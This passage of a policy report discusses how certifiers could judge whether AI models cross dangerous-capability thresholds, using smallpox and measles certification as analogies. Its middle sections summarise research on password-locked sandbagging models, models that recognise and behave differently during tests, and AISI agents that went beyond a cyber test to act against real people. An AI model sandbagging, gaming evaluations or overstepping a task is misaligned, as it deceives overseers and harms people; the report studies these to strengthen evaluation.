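A single success can prove that a model has an ability, but failures can't rule it out, however many there are, because another approach might have worked. Similarly, thousands of negative laboratory tests could only make the claim that smallpox was gone more credible, whereas one confirmed case caught from another person would have refuted it.

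The certifier still has to verify the success, which includes checking that the model didn't pass by exploiting a fault in the test. At Zero Energy, for example, the certifier would need to check the logs to see which parts of each attack depended on the router error.

A successful test also shows only that the model can do the task under the conditions tested. AISI showed that the Astra models can take over one fairly well-built simulated network that nobody is actively defending. AISI says this supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating, which seems right, but OpenAI's definition refers to many hardened systems in the real world. Someone still has to judge whether taking over the simulated network is good enough evidence that the models meet that definition. And if a threshold requires a model to succeed reliably, one success is not enough. Mythos Preview, for example, completed The Last Ones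 in only three of ten attempts.

A single success can't show that a model has crossed a threshold defined by how much it helps people. A novice who completes a difficult laboratory procedure with a model's help might have managed without it. Finding out requires comparing a group that uses the model with a group that doesn't.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked in a laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The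 other 76 had the internet but no AI models.

The five tasks represented stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Participants received safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was the share of participants who completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with the models cutting the success rate to about a quarter of the rate without them, or raising it to more than two and a half times that rate.

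How informative that result is depends on how the threshold is worded. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the published counts make a rise of more than about 7 percentage points unlikely. A certifier could therefore have found "not crossed" under the example rule given earlier in this report, which required a rise of at least 20 points. If the rule had instead set the threshold at a doubling of the success rate, the same data would have led to a finding of "cannot rule out".

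The choice of task also affects the result. In the group with models, 69% succeeded at growing and maintaining human cells, compared with 55% in the group without. The 95% interval for this 14-point difference is roughly −2 to 29, so for this task alone the trial could not rule out a 20-point effect.

The researchers had expected 18.8% of people to finish without the models and 40.4% with them, many more than did. Given the rates they saw, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Statisticians call this chance the trial's power, and it corresponds to the sensitivity of a surveillance system. If a certifier thought a doubling was as likely as not before the trial, a negative result at 36% power should leave them only about 60% confident that there was none.

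More detailed measures pointed to some benefit. A larger share of the group with models reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers designed this analysis after the trial, when they already knew how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The most plausible reading is still that the models helped modestly.

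The biggest reason for caution in using the trial today is the age of its models. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. All of these are now well over a year old, so the result is very weak evidence about Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong and colleagues advise against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. They also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which could make a real attempt harder.

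The trial's more lasting use is as evidence about other tests. Models in 2025 already outperformed experts on written questions about laboratory work, yet novices who used them did little better than novices who didn't. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A high score on a written test is therefore weak evidence that a model has crossed a threshold for helping novices.

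A certifier would also want to know who funded the research. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, which had one representative on the advisory board. The researchers consulted their funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it. They also registered their main measure before the work began, which is a reasonable protection because it prevents anyone from choosing a more convenient one afterwards.

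### Evidence from use in the world

Evidence from real use is the most realistic but usually arrives last. A confirmed attack by a model shows that it has the capability. A lack of known attacks is weaker evidence that a model lacks the capability than a failed test, because safeguards may have blocked attempts, attackers hide their methods, and a model used only inside a company has no outside users.

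Testers can get closer to real conditions, but at some risk. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents had gone beyond their task in one of its cyber tests and taken sustained action against real people. The institute had given the agents internet access because real attackers would have it. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, with tighter limits on internet access and with staff or software monitoring each test as it ran.

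The limits were clearly necessary, but they may make a test less sensitive, because a model that cannot look something up or download a tool may fail where an attacker's copy would succeed. A certifier could reduce this effect by stocking the sealed network with the reference material and tools an attacker would probably use.

### Models that do less than they can

A test can also miss an ability because the testers did not bring it out, sometimes unintentionally. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with AI models never uploaded a photograph, although much of the work involved judging things by eye. The trial was a fair test of what beginners get out of a model, but a poor one of what someone who had learned to use it could get.

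Deliberate sandbagging is harder to deal with. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) measured how well investigators could detect it. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to imitate a much smaller model's answers on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a secret password. The other three were honest, though the team gave some of them odd habits, such as switching languages while reasoning, to confuse the investigators.

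A second team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how the first team had made them. It spent up to 160 hours of staff time reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining signals inside the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", one of the two sandbaggers.

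The investigators then received up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models. They still classified only two of the five correctly, but training on a single correct worked example of the task restored both sandbagging models to full performance. The researchers established this for one of the two models only after the game. Some honest models also improved with training, which made it hard to tell which models had been sandbagging.

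For a certifier, getting the model to show the ability matters more than finding out why it first scored poorly. If one worked example turns a poor score into a good one, the model has the ability and can easily be prompted to use it, so the higher score is the one to compare with the threshold. Whether the model had been hiding the ability still matters for deciding how far to trust its other results.

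However, the method worked only when the example came from the same kind of task. Training the models on other tasks did not restore the ability, and neither did training them to stop refusing requests. To test for help with a biological weapon, a certifier might therefore need a correct demonstration of something very close to the dangerous work, which few people could write and nobody should circulate. The certifier would also need permission to train the model, which is far more access than sending it questions requires.

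Taylor and colleagues tested only one team of investigators on ten models, five of them in a practice round, so their study gives no reliable detection rate. They also built the sandbagging into the models themselves. A model that had learned to hide an ability in pursuit of its own goals might be easier to catch, because its written reasoning might reveal the sandbagging, or harder to correct, because it might resist training.

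### Models that recognise tests

A model can underperform selectively only if it can tell a test from real use, and models are getting good at this. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked each of 12 models to judge whether 746 records came from tests or real use. Of these, 413 came from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions.

The researchers scored the models by how often they would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best. Stronger models have since succeeded all of these, and they can probably tell tests from real use more reliably.

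Poor elicitation affects even this measurement. The question wording that worked best for one model sometimes worked hardly better than guessing for another, and using the same questions for all models lowered some scores by up to 0.08.

Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of all six models they examined, with scores above 0.7 on the same kind of scale. Counting the remarks about tests in a model's written reasoning therefore gives only a minimum estimate of how often it recognises them.

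Li and colleagues measured only whether models recognise a test, which is different from whether they act on that recognition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models wrote that they were in a test, it had little effect on what they did. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 openly available models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which aspect of test recognition was measured.

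The evidence so far gives a certifier more reason to worry about tests of a model's conduct than about tests of its abilities. A model that recognises a test of honesty can pass by being honest only during the test, whereas a model that recognises a hacking exercise has no obvious reason to do badly unless it would gain from a low score. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* records that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

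One partial remedy is to change the model's internal activity while it takes the test. Hua and colleagues, whom the same paper cites, trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved as it did with real users. A certifier would need access to the model's internals to do this, and the method might not work on a model that learned to react to tests without researchers training it to.

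### How smallpox programmes checked their searchers

Smallpox programmes had to allow for careless searchers and for people who did not want to report cases. *The Certification of Eradication* describes several ways the programmes tested their own searches.

The simplest check was to search some of the same places again. WHO's staff insisted on this in every country preparing for certification. Each month, special assessment teams revisited up to 10% of the places searchers had covered, choosing the houses and villages at random so that the searchers could not know which ones to search carefully.

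A second team could rerun a random sample of the first team's tests and read the full records. It would catch broken tools, refusals that the first team had counted as inability, and successes that an automatic marker had missed. It should choose the sample after the first team has finished.

For red-teaming, it would be better for the second team to start without seeing the first team's results. Suppose each team finds ten ways to get dangerous help from a model, and five of them are the same. The second team has found half of what the first team found, so it has probably found about half of everything, which suggests a total of about 20. If only one of the ten were the same, the estimated total would be 100, and the teams together would have found only 19. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. The method assumes that the two teams search independently. It gives no estimate if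 neither team finds anything, so it is more useful for judging safeguards than for a finding of "not crossed".

#### Old scars and hidden abilities

One clever check used smallpox scars. About 70% of survivors of the severe Asian form had permanent pockmarks on their faces. In western Africa, where the last case occurred in 1970, teams examined large numbers of children up to the age of 15. Some of these children had caught smallpox while it was still common, so a competent team was bound to find some with scars. If a team found none, WHO doubted the team's work. The age of the youngest scarred child also independently indicated when smallpox had last spread.

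Taylor and colleagues' two sandbagging models could serve the same purpose. A certifier could give its testers several models, including one with a hidden ability known to the certifier, without telling them which one has it. If the testers failed to bring out that ability, their failure to find one in the developer's model would be weak evidence that it has none. The investigators in the auditing game would have failed this check before they were allowed to train the models.

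Pockmarks were reliable evidence of past smallpox only where the severe form had spread. The milder form left clear scars on only 7% of patients examined in Somalia a year after they recovered, so the programmes in Somalia, Ethiopia and Brazil did not rely on pockmarks. Similarly, a control model is a fair check only if its hidden ability is about as hard to find as the one the certifier is worried about. Taylor and colleagues warn that models locked with a password may be unusually easy to unlock. Using several control models, each hiding its ability in a different way, would make the check harder to pass by luck.

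AISI had planted no way into Zero Energy, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures could at first have meant that the network was impossible to break into. The Astra models' later success provided a different kind of control, because it showed that a way in existed and that the older model had missed it.

#### Chickenpox as a stand-in

Where scars were of little use, the programmes watched for chickenpox, which causes a similar rash. A system that detected most chickenpox cases would very likely have detected smallpox too. WHO's laboratories tested 4,650 specimens in 1978 and 4,280 in 1979 and found no smallpox. Most of the specimens came from people with chickenpox, which was evidence that health workers were still checking rashes and sending samples.

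The AI counterpart is a harmless ability that resembles the dangerous one. If specialists know that a model is good at troubleshooting ordinary cell cultures, a certifier can check whether its testers can show this with the same tools and novices. The cell culture task in Hong and colleagues' trial worked a little like this. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, so the trial could at least detect help of that size.

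This check has a weakness that chickenpox did not have, because a developer's safety training targets dangerous subjects. A model may therefore show the harmless skill and still withhold the dangerous one. One of the two sandbagging models in the auditing game performed normally on everything except hacking exercises. A certifier would need both the harmless stand-in and the control model.

#### Rumours

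In 1974 India began keeping registers of suspected smallpox, which later included every case of fever with a rash. Qualified staff investigated each entry. In 1978 WHO set up an international register in Geneva. Some of the most valuable reports came from outside official channels. Embassies told WHO about imported cases in Somalia long before the government did. In 1971 an American epidemiologist noticed people with smallpox in a television news film about a refugee camp in West Bengal, revealing an outbreak that neither the government nor WHO knew about.

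A register for an AI threshold could collect reports of the capability from users, security researchers and the developer's own staff. Someone outside the developer would investigate each report and record whether it was a real sign of the capability, an exaggeration or a misunderstanding. Most entries would be false alarms, as they were in the smallpox register. An empty register would be more worrying than a full one, because it would suggest that people did not know where to report or did not expect anyone to listen.

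#### Rewards that nobody collects

WHO's $1,000 reward brought in many reports, including some from France and the United States, but all were false alarms. Nobody collected the money, which was good evidence because so many people knew about the reward. Search teams in several countries asked villagers whether they had heard of a reward and how much it was. The programmes had raised the amount several times, so the amount villagers named also showed how recently the news had reached them.

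A certifier could offer a bounty to anyone who gets a model to complete a harmless task that stands in for the dangerous one. A valid claim could establish that the model had crossed a threshold for what it can do by itself. Readers could interpret an unclaimed bounty only if they knew how many qualified people had tried and for how long. The lack of a winner would be some evidence that the model was below the threshold if 500 specialists had worked on the task for a month, but would mean almost nothing if ten people had glanced at the rules.

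The size of the reward is also harder to set than it was for smallpox. A villager who knew of a case had no other buyer for the information, but someone who discovers how to make a model break into important systems might be able to sell the method for far more than the bounty, or use it. Entrants would need a version of the model without safeguards, or they would mostly be testing the safeguards. The certifier would have to vet them and keep their number small, but an unclaimed bounty is weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability when fewer people have searched for it.

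## Reaching a verdict, reviewing it and withdrawing it

Even good tests can leave a certifier with mixed evidence, such as a high exam score and a laboratory trial too small to settle much. The certifier therefore needs to know which verdicts it can give, how sure it must be before giving each one, and how to withdraw a verdict later. The smallpox commissions are the best guide to giving verdicts, but measles certification is a better guide to withdrawing them, because three countries lost the status certifiers had granted them in November 2026.

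### Two verdicts for smallpox, three for AI

From Indonesia onwards, according to *The Certification of Eradication*, WHO asked the members of every smallpox commission to declare either that they were satisfied that smallpox was gone or that they would be satisfied if the country took specific measures. They could not reject the claim outright or just express unease. A sceptical member had to say what would remove the doubt, so the government always knew what to do next.

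The commissions had no need for a verdict of "smallpox is present", because one confirmed case would have ended the discussion. An AI certifier does need a positive verdict, which makes three:

- "Crossed" means that someone has demonstrated the capability, or that the evidence for it meets a standard set in advance.
- "Not crossed" means that the probability that the model has the capability is below a limit set in advance.
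- "Cannot be excluded" covers everything in between. The certifier must add a list of the tests or documents that could lead to one of the other verdicts.

The third verdict is close to the smallpox commissions' second conclusion. Developers already say they "cannot rule out" a crossing, but they have sometimes responded with full safeguards and sometimes treated the model as below the threshold. A certifier would have to choose one response in its rules. Requiring the same safeguards as a "crossed" verdict would give the developer a reason to run the tests on the list.

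The list will never be enough for some thresholds. Nobody can run a decisive experiment on whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon, so a capable model might stay in the middle category for as long as people use it. That is tolerable if the safeguards impose little burden, but otherwise a serious problem.

### Matching the scrutiny to the risk

WHO examined countries at four levels of scrutiny. Countries where smallpox had been common until recently received a full commission. Some others had a shorter visit from a few experts, or sent a detailed report for the Global Commission to review. Countries that had long been free of the disease only had to sign a statement.

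Even the full commissions asked for less evidence where the risk was lower. Western Africa had its last case in 1970, and by the time a commission assessed its 15 countries in 1976, special surveillance had largely lapsed. WHO used a standard questionnaire there instead of the elaborate documentation it had required in Indonesia. It reasoned that local health staff, who had noticed outbreaks of Lassa fever and Ebola within six months, were unlikely to have missed smallpox for six years. By contrast, the last countries to stop transmission, including India and Somalia, searched house to house several times.

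A similar scale would let AI certifiers spend most of their time on the few models that might be close to a threshold.

| Scrutiny | AI models it would suit | What the certifier would do |
|---|---|---|
| Full examination | A developer's most capable model, or one whose last verdict was "cannot be excluded" | Work inside the company and run its own tests |
| Short visit | A certified model with further training or better tools | Repeat the tests most likely to give a new result |
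| Written report | A model clearly weaker than one already certified | Review a standard questionnaire and the raw results |
| Signed statement | A small model that fails the early filters | Accept a named executive's declaration, and fully examine a few such models at random |

The certifier should assign the category, since a developer would be tempted to describe a major upgrade as a minor one. It should assign a separate category for each threshold, because a small model trained mainly on biological data might need a full examination for weapons but only a signed statement for hacking.

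### How sure is sure enough

The limit for "not crossed" should depend on what the safeguards cost and what they would prevent. Suppose the safeguards cost C, whether or not the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, they prevent a loss of L. With a probability p that it has crossed, going without them means an expected loss of p × L, so they are worth having whenever

p × L > C, or p > C / L

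If the safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion, L is 50 times C and the limit is 2%. If a certifier is 85% confident that the capability is absent, the 15% chance that it is present is far above that limit. The Nigerian estimates gave roughly the same confidence before polio reappeared. At 15%, the expected loss is $150 million, more than seven times the cost of the safeguards.

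For a negative result to bring the probability that a model has the capability below 2%, the test must be very sensitive. If the certifier starts from a probability of 50%, the test needs a sensitivity of about 98%. If the certifier starts from 10%, it still needs about 82%. Hardly any AI test has a measured sensitivity, let alone one that high, so certifiers will have to return a verdict of "cannot be excluded" for many advanced models.

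The obvious objection is that the rule proves too much. A pandemic could cost trillions of dollars. If L were 10,000 times C, the limit would be 0.01%, no test could meet it, and there would be little point in testing. The objection has some force, but it is weaker once the safeguards are considered one at a time, because each has its own cost. Suppose again that the possible loss is $1 billion, and that each of these measures would prevent all of it:

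| Measure | Cost | Worth having if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring of users | $10 million | 1% |
| Access for vetted users only | $50 million | 5% |
| A halt to development | $400 million | 40% |

At a probability of 15%, either of the first two measures would be worth its cost, but a halt would not. In practice the measures overlap. If monitoring and vetting already prevented 90% of the loss, a halt could save only the remaining $100 million, so it would not be worth $400 million even if it were certain that the model had crossed the threshold. A negative finding can therefore be strong enough to make a halt unnecessary but too weak to justify dropping the cheap safeguards.

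The estimate of L is also a weak point, because anyone free to choose it can justify any safeguard, or none. Whoever writes the policy should publish the ratio C / L before testing starts. They may also want a limit below C / L, since many people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe, as they do when they insure their homes.

### Who pays for each mistake

If a certifier wrongly finds that a model has not crossed a threshold, the public bears most of the harm. If it wrongly finds that the model has crossed one, the developer loses sales and some users lose a useful tool. The clearest example is biomedical researchers who cannot get help with legitimate work. C should include these users' losses as well as the developer's.

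A developer that weighed only its own interests would set the limit too high. In the example with a 2% limit, suppose the developer expected to bear a tenth of the loss, through lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Safeguards would then be worth their cost to the developer only if the probability that the model had crossed the threshold was above 20%. If it expected to bear less than a fiftieth of the loss, safeguards would not be worth their cost to it even if the model had certainly crossed the threshold.

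This is a strong reason to put the burden of proof on the developer, so that the safeguards apply unless the evidence shows that the model falls short of the threshold. The developer also holds most of the evidence and can pay for more. The smallpox commissions likewise put the burden on governments. This burden would be harsh on a small company that can't afford an eight-week trial, but most small companies wouldn't need one because they would fall into the lower categories of scrutiny.

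Certifiers also have an incentive to be too cautious. People will blame a panel for a disaster it failed to foresee, but few will notice safeguards that turned out to be unnecessary, so the panel may answer "cannot be excluded" every time. One check is to have members forecast the results of the next round of tests. A member who regularly expects far more capability than the tests find is probably too cautious, although the tests may have missed something.

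The C / L rule also shows where to separate the finding from the decision. The panel estimates p, and others settle C and L. If the same people settle all three, a disagreement about cost can appear as a disagreement about probability. A member who thinks a halt would be ruinous might put p at 1% instead of 3%, perhaps without realising why. Giving the decision to others reduces this bias but can't remove it, because members will usually know what their estimate is likely to lead to.

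### Dissent, deadlines and appeals

Panel members will sometimes disagree, and how their views are combined can decide the verdict. Suppose five of seven members put the probability of a crossing at 1% and the other two put it at 20%. If the limit is 2%, a majority vote would produce "not crossed", but averaging the seven estimates gives about 6%, which would produce "cannot be excluded".

Averaging makes better use of the doubters' views, but it gives one extreme member a lot of power. If six members said 0.5% and the seventh said 50%, the average would be almost 8%. As the smallpox commissions' second conclusion suggests, the panel could ask the dissenter to name a practical test that would change his or her mind, and then have someone run it. If the dissenter can't name one, the panel could give that estimate less weight, and publish it with the reasons so that the decision-making body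 can see both.

Deadlines need a rule for what happens when they are missed. A panel could give a provisional verdict within days and a final one within about a month. The safeguards would stay in place until the final verdict, so a developer that asked for more time would have to keep them for longer. A slow panel would have the same effect through no fault of the developer, so the developer should be able to ask the body that appointed the panel to replace it.

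Appeals should go to people who did not make the original finding, and should need a specific ground, such as a faulty test, a breach of procedure or a member's undisclosed conflict of interest. The safeguards would again stay in place during an appeal. New evidence is better handled by a fresh test than by an appeal. Outsiders also need a right to challenge a finding, because a developer will appeal only against "crossed" or "cannot be excluded". Without that right, nobody would appeal against a mistaken "not crossed", the error that could hurt the most people.

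### How three countries lost their measles status

Certifiers of measles elimination have to keep reviewing their verdicts, because travellers carry the virus back into countries that have got rid of it. In the Americas, an independent commission that reports to the director of PAHO, WHO's regional office, reviews every country each year. A country keeps its status as long as it contains the outbreaks that travellers start. Under the criterion in PAHO's *Measles elimination status in the United States and Mexico* (2026), it loses that status if a chain of transmission of the same genotype and lineage (in effect, one family of the virus) continues in the country without interruption for 12 months or more.

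#### Canada's loss in 2025

Canada was the first country to lose its measles elimination status in the recent series of losses. The commission met in Mexico City from 4 to 7 November 2025 and reported that the virus had circulated in Canada for at least 12 months. The director, Jarbas Barbosa, agreed, and PAHO (2025) announced the result on 10 November. Under the rules, one country's loss ends the status of the whole region. Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026) notes that the Americas became the first WHO region to eliminate measles in 2016 and regained elimination status only in 2024, after Venezuela and Brazil stopped transmission.

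In the ruling on Canada, the burden of proof was on the country rather than the commission. Canada lost its status because its authorities could not prove that several outbreaks of one strain were unrelated, PAHO's head of immunisation, Daniel Salas, said in KFF Health News' *While Scientists Race To Study Spread of Measles in US*.

#### One American outbreak or two

The United States had the same problem. A large outbreak began in Texas on 20 January 2025 and seemed to end that July, by which time measles was spreading in Utah. If the Utah cases descended from the Texas ones, a single chain of transmission had passed 12 months in January 2026, but if a traveller had brought the virus to Utah from abroad, the 12-month count restarted.

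American officials argued that the outbreaks were separate. Noel Brewer, who chaired an independent committee reviewing the US data for PAHO, told Steenhuysen (2026) that new cases in Texas seemed to have stopped in July, three weeks before the outbreak on the Utah-Arizona border began. The head of genetic sequencing at Utah's public health laboratory thought the two strains were "different enough" to suggest they were unrelated. But William Moss, an epidemiologist at Johns Hopkins University, warned that unreported cases could make one chain look like two. Many of the people affected distrusted health officials and might not have reported their illness.

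ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, compared more than 1,800 complete genomes of the virus. A sample from the first days of the Texas outbreak and one taken in Utah in May 2026 differed in only 12 of nearly 16,000 genetic letters. By May 2025 a virus in Texas carried five particular mutations, and a virus with the same five appeared in Utah in June, before the Texas outbreak had ended. That timing is hard to reconcile with a three-week gap.

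The genomes could not show whether the chain of transmission had been broken. None of the more than 400 published Canadian genomes belonged to the same branch of the family tree, but nobody had published any from Mexico or Ontario, so the virus could have left the United States and come back. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) correctly told ProPublica that sequencing alone cannot show whether transmission has been continuous. This did not help the United States, because it had to show that there had been a break.

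The definition of measles elimination is clear, especially compared with AI thresholds, and CIDRAP's opinion piece *Call it what it is* argued that it "leaves little room for interpretation". Scientists still spent months arguing over whether two outbreaks were a single one, and the burden of proof mattered as much as the definition. According to PBS's *The U.S. is on the verge of losing its measles elimination status*, Andrew Pavia, a Utah physician and longtime CDC consultant, expected the commission to "err on the side of declaring it a loss".

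#### The ruling of November 2026

The commission had first invited the United States and Mexico to a special meeting on 13 April 2026. In March, PAHO moved the review to the commission's regular meeting in November. PAHO's *Update on the review of measles elimination status* (2026) explains that the move would simplify the process and that the CDC was still sequencing complete genomes. ProPublica reported that American officials had asked for more time. The analysis was new and worth doing, but the United States kept its elimination status in the meantime.

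The commission met from 10 to 13 November 2026, concluded that measles was again endemic (continuously present) in the United States, Mexico and Bolivia, and recommended withdrawing all three countries' elimination status. Barbosa accepted the recommendation and announced it on 17 November. EconoTimes' *U.S., Mexico and Bolivia Lose National Measles Elimination Status* (2026) gives PAHO's starting dates for the three chains of transmission as 20 January 2025 for the United States, 1 February for Mexico and 16 April for Bolivia. The American chain had therefore passed the 12-month mark almost ten months before the ruling.

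Because the commission only recommends, a director could in theory overrule it to please a powerful government. In *US Stands To Lose Measles Elimination Status* (Samantaroy, 2026), Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law, said that "raw political pressure on PAHO" was the only way the United States could keep its status. If anyone applied such pressure, it failed. The commission's conclusion had also leaked by 14 November, which would have made it hard to reverse quietly. An AI panel could get the same protection without a leak by publishing its finding before anyone decides how to respond.

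Neither the American nor the Mexican government seems to have contested the finding once PAHO announced it. The CDC's director, Erica Schwartz, played down its importance, saying that vaccination, not the designation, protects Americans, according to ABC News' *After US officially loses measles elimination status* (2026). The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., promised to work to regain the status. Mexico's health ministry denied that there was cause for alarm, pointing to a sustained fall in cases and the number of people vaccinated, according to Vázquez's *Salud descarta situación de alarma en México* (2026).

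The reaction was probably mild partly because little was at stake. A PAHO spokesperson told Scientific American that losing the status "does not carry formal sanctions", and the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina described such rulings as largely symbolic (Bettelheim, 2026, *U.S. loses measles elimination status*). Low stakes make it easier for a commission to rule against a powerful country and for that country to treat the ruling as unimportant. A developer facing costly safeguards would fight an unfavourable ruling much harder.

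To regain its status, a country must go 12 consecutive months without endemic transmission. It must also submit a corrective plan and evidence that it is vaccinating enough people and can find and contain outbreaks. Canada has stopped the chain of transmission that led to the loss of its status but has not yet regained it.

### What should end a "not crossed" finding

Alongside its finding that smallpox was gone, the Global Commission made a second one, that there was no evidence the disease would return. An AI certifier can't offer that kind of assurance. Its finding covers a model as people can use it now, so it resembles a country's measles status more than the smallpox declaration. At least four kinds of event should end it early:

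1. The developer updates the model. Further training can add abilities or bring out hidden ones, so the developer should report every change and let the certifier decide how closely to look.
2. The model gets new tools. Software that lets it plan longer tasks or control laboratory equipment could take it over a threshold without any change to the model itself.
3. Computing gets much cheaper. Suppose an attacker needs about 300 attempts, at $100 each, to be fairly sure of one success. That costs $30,000. After a tenfold fall in price it costs $3,000, which many more people can afford.
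4. There is an incident. Someone might confirm that the model helped with a real attack, or discover that a test behind the finding was faulty.

After any of these events, the safeguards would apply until the certifier had tested the model again. This rule would give developers a reason to hide incidents and to describe updates as trivial, so the finding also needs to expire on a set date, whether or not anyone has reported an event.

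The C / L rule can help to set that date. Suppose the certifier puts the probability of a crossing at 1% on the day of the verdict, and the limit is 2%. Suppose also that each month brings a 0.25% chance that a new tool or technique takes the model over the threshold. The finding should then last about four months:

(2% − 1%) / 0.25% per month = 4 months

If better tests had brought the starting figure down to 0.5%, the certificate could last six months. With a starting figure of 1.9%, it would be out of date within two weeks. Stronger evidence makes a certificate last longer, which gives developers a reason to pay for good tests.

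The monthly rate is the hardest of these numbers to know. Certifiers could estimate it by keeping some older models and testing them every few months with the latest tools. If one in 20 of the models that had fallen short of a threshold crossed it within a year, the rate would be about 0.4% a month. It would probably be higher for hacking, where new software can quickly make a model more capable, than for laboratory work.

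A finding should also lapse unless the certifier renews it. Measles elimination status lasts until somebody withdraws it, so the United States could keep it for months while scientists studied genomes. If the status had expired automatically after 12 months of apparently continuous spread, American officials would have had more reason to hurry. Automatic expiry would create a lot of work for AI certifiers, because new models arrive every few weeks while older ones are still on sale. Certifiers could renew most findings by rerunning automated tests and reviewing a short written report, and developers could avoid some renewals by retiring models that few people use.

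A finding of "crossed" does not need an expiry date, because a model that has demonstrated an ability does not lose it with time. The developer could try to train the ability out, but would then have to show that it was gone and not just hidden. If the world became better protected, for instance because every supplier of DNA screened its orders, a government might reasonably lift some of the safeguards. That would be a new decision about how to respond and would not change the finding.

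### Models that nobody can recall

Withdrawing a finding is useful only if somebody can still act on the withdrawal. When a developer runs a model on its own computers, it can add safeguards within hours or switch the model off. With an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download, people can keep copies on their own machines, remove the safeguards and train the model further. If a certifier later discovers that the model has crossed a threshold, no one can get those copies back.

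A "not crossed" finding for an open-weight model therefore has to hold for as long as people might use it. With the figures above, the probability that a model has crossed would rise from 1% to about 15% after five years, far over the 2% limit. Periodic re-testing would reveal the problem, but the developer would have no way to restore the safeguards. WHO left itself more room for error with smallpox by keeping a reserve of vaccine in case the disease returned.

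Supporters of open release can fairly reply that by then an old model may add very little danger, because everyone will have better ones. That is true if the newer models are also open, but if they are all closely guarded, an old open model that has crossed the threshold could be the easiest one for an attacker to use. Open models also let independent researchers study and improve them, and the calculation should count the loss of that benefit if the weights are withheld.

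A late finding would still be of some use. Companies that host copies of the model could stop offering them, and the people who defend likely targets would know what to expect. But the verdict before release matters most, and it should be stricter than for a model the developer controls. The testers should include a team that trains the model further on dangerous tasks, as an attacker could. They should also require the model to fall well short of the threshold, because future tools may make it more capable.

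Developers could make the choice less abrupt by releasing in stages. A developer might first run the model on its own computers for six months and let vetted outsiders adapt it there. It would then publish the weights only if the certifier renewed the finding. Six months of use won't reveal everything people could build with the model in five years, but during that time the developer can still switch it off.

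## Certifying a threshold on which a contract depends

Two companies that sign a contract usually have opposing interests, so each has a reason to catch mistakes that favour the other. Most safety findings lack this check. But the companies also need a decision about the threshold that neither can easily reopen, because money or rights change hands as soon as it is made. The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft shows how hard it is to get such a decision when the contract depends on a vague word.

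### From a charter to a contract

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In 2019, the company announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The contract behind that announcement became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against both companies. According to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page contract defined AGI almost exactly as the charter did.

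Under OpenAI's structure, as the company describes it in a passage quoted by Fortune (2024), "the board determines when we've attained AGI" and Microsoft's licence excludes any AGI system. Microsoft could therefore lose access to the most valuable technology it had paid for because its supplier decided that the technology was AGI.

Accounts differ on how much this worried Microsoft at the time. Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati write in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* that its executives had few reservations in 2019. The Algorithmage's *OpenAI's Future with Microsoft Hangs on the Limits of AI Intelligence* (2025) reports that some of them objected to the clause as arbitrary and unenforceable. The objection was a good one, because the definition doesn't specify whether "most" work means most jobs, most hours or most wages, or whether it includes work done by hand.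 A system that outperformed every lawyer and programmer but couldn't do manual work might pass on one reading and fail on another. It is also unclear whether the system has to outperform an average worker or an expert, and at what cost.

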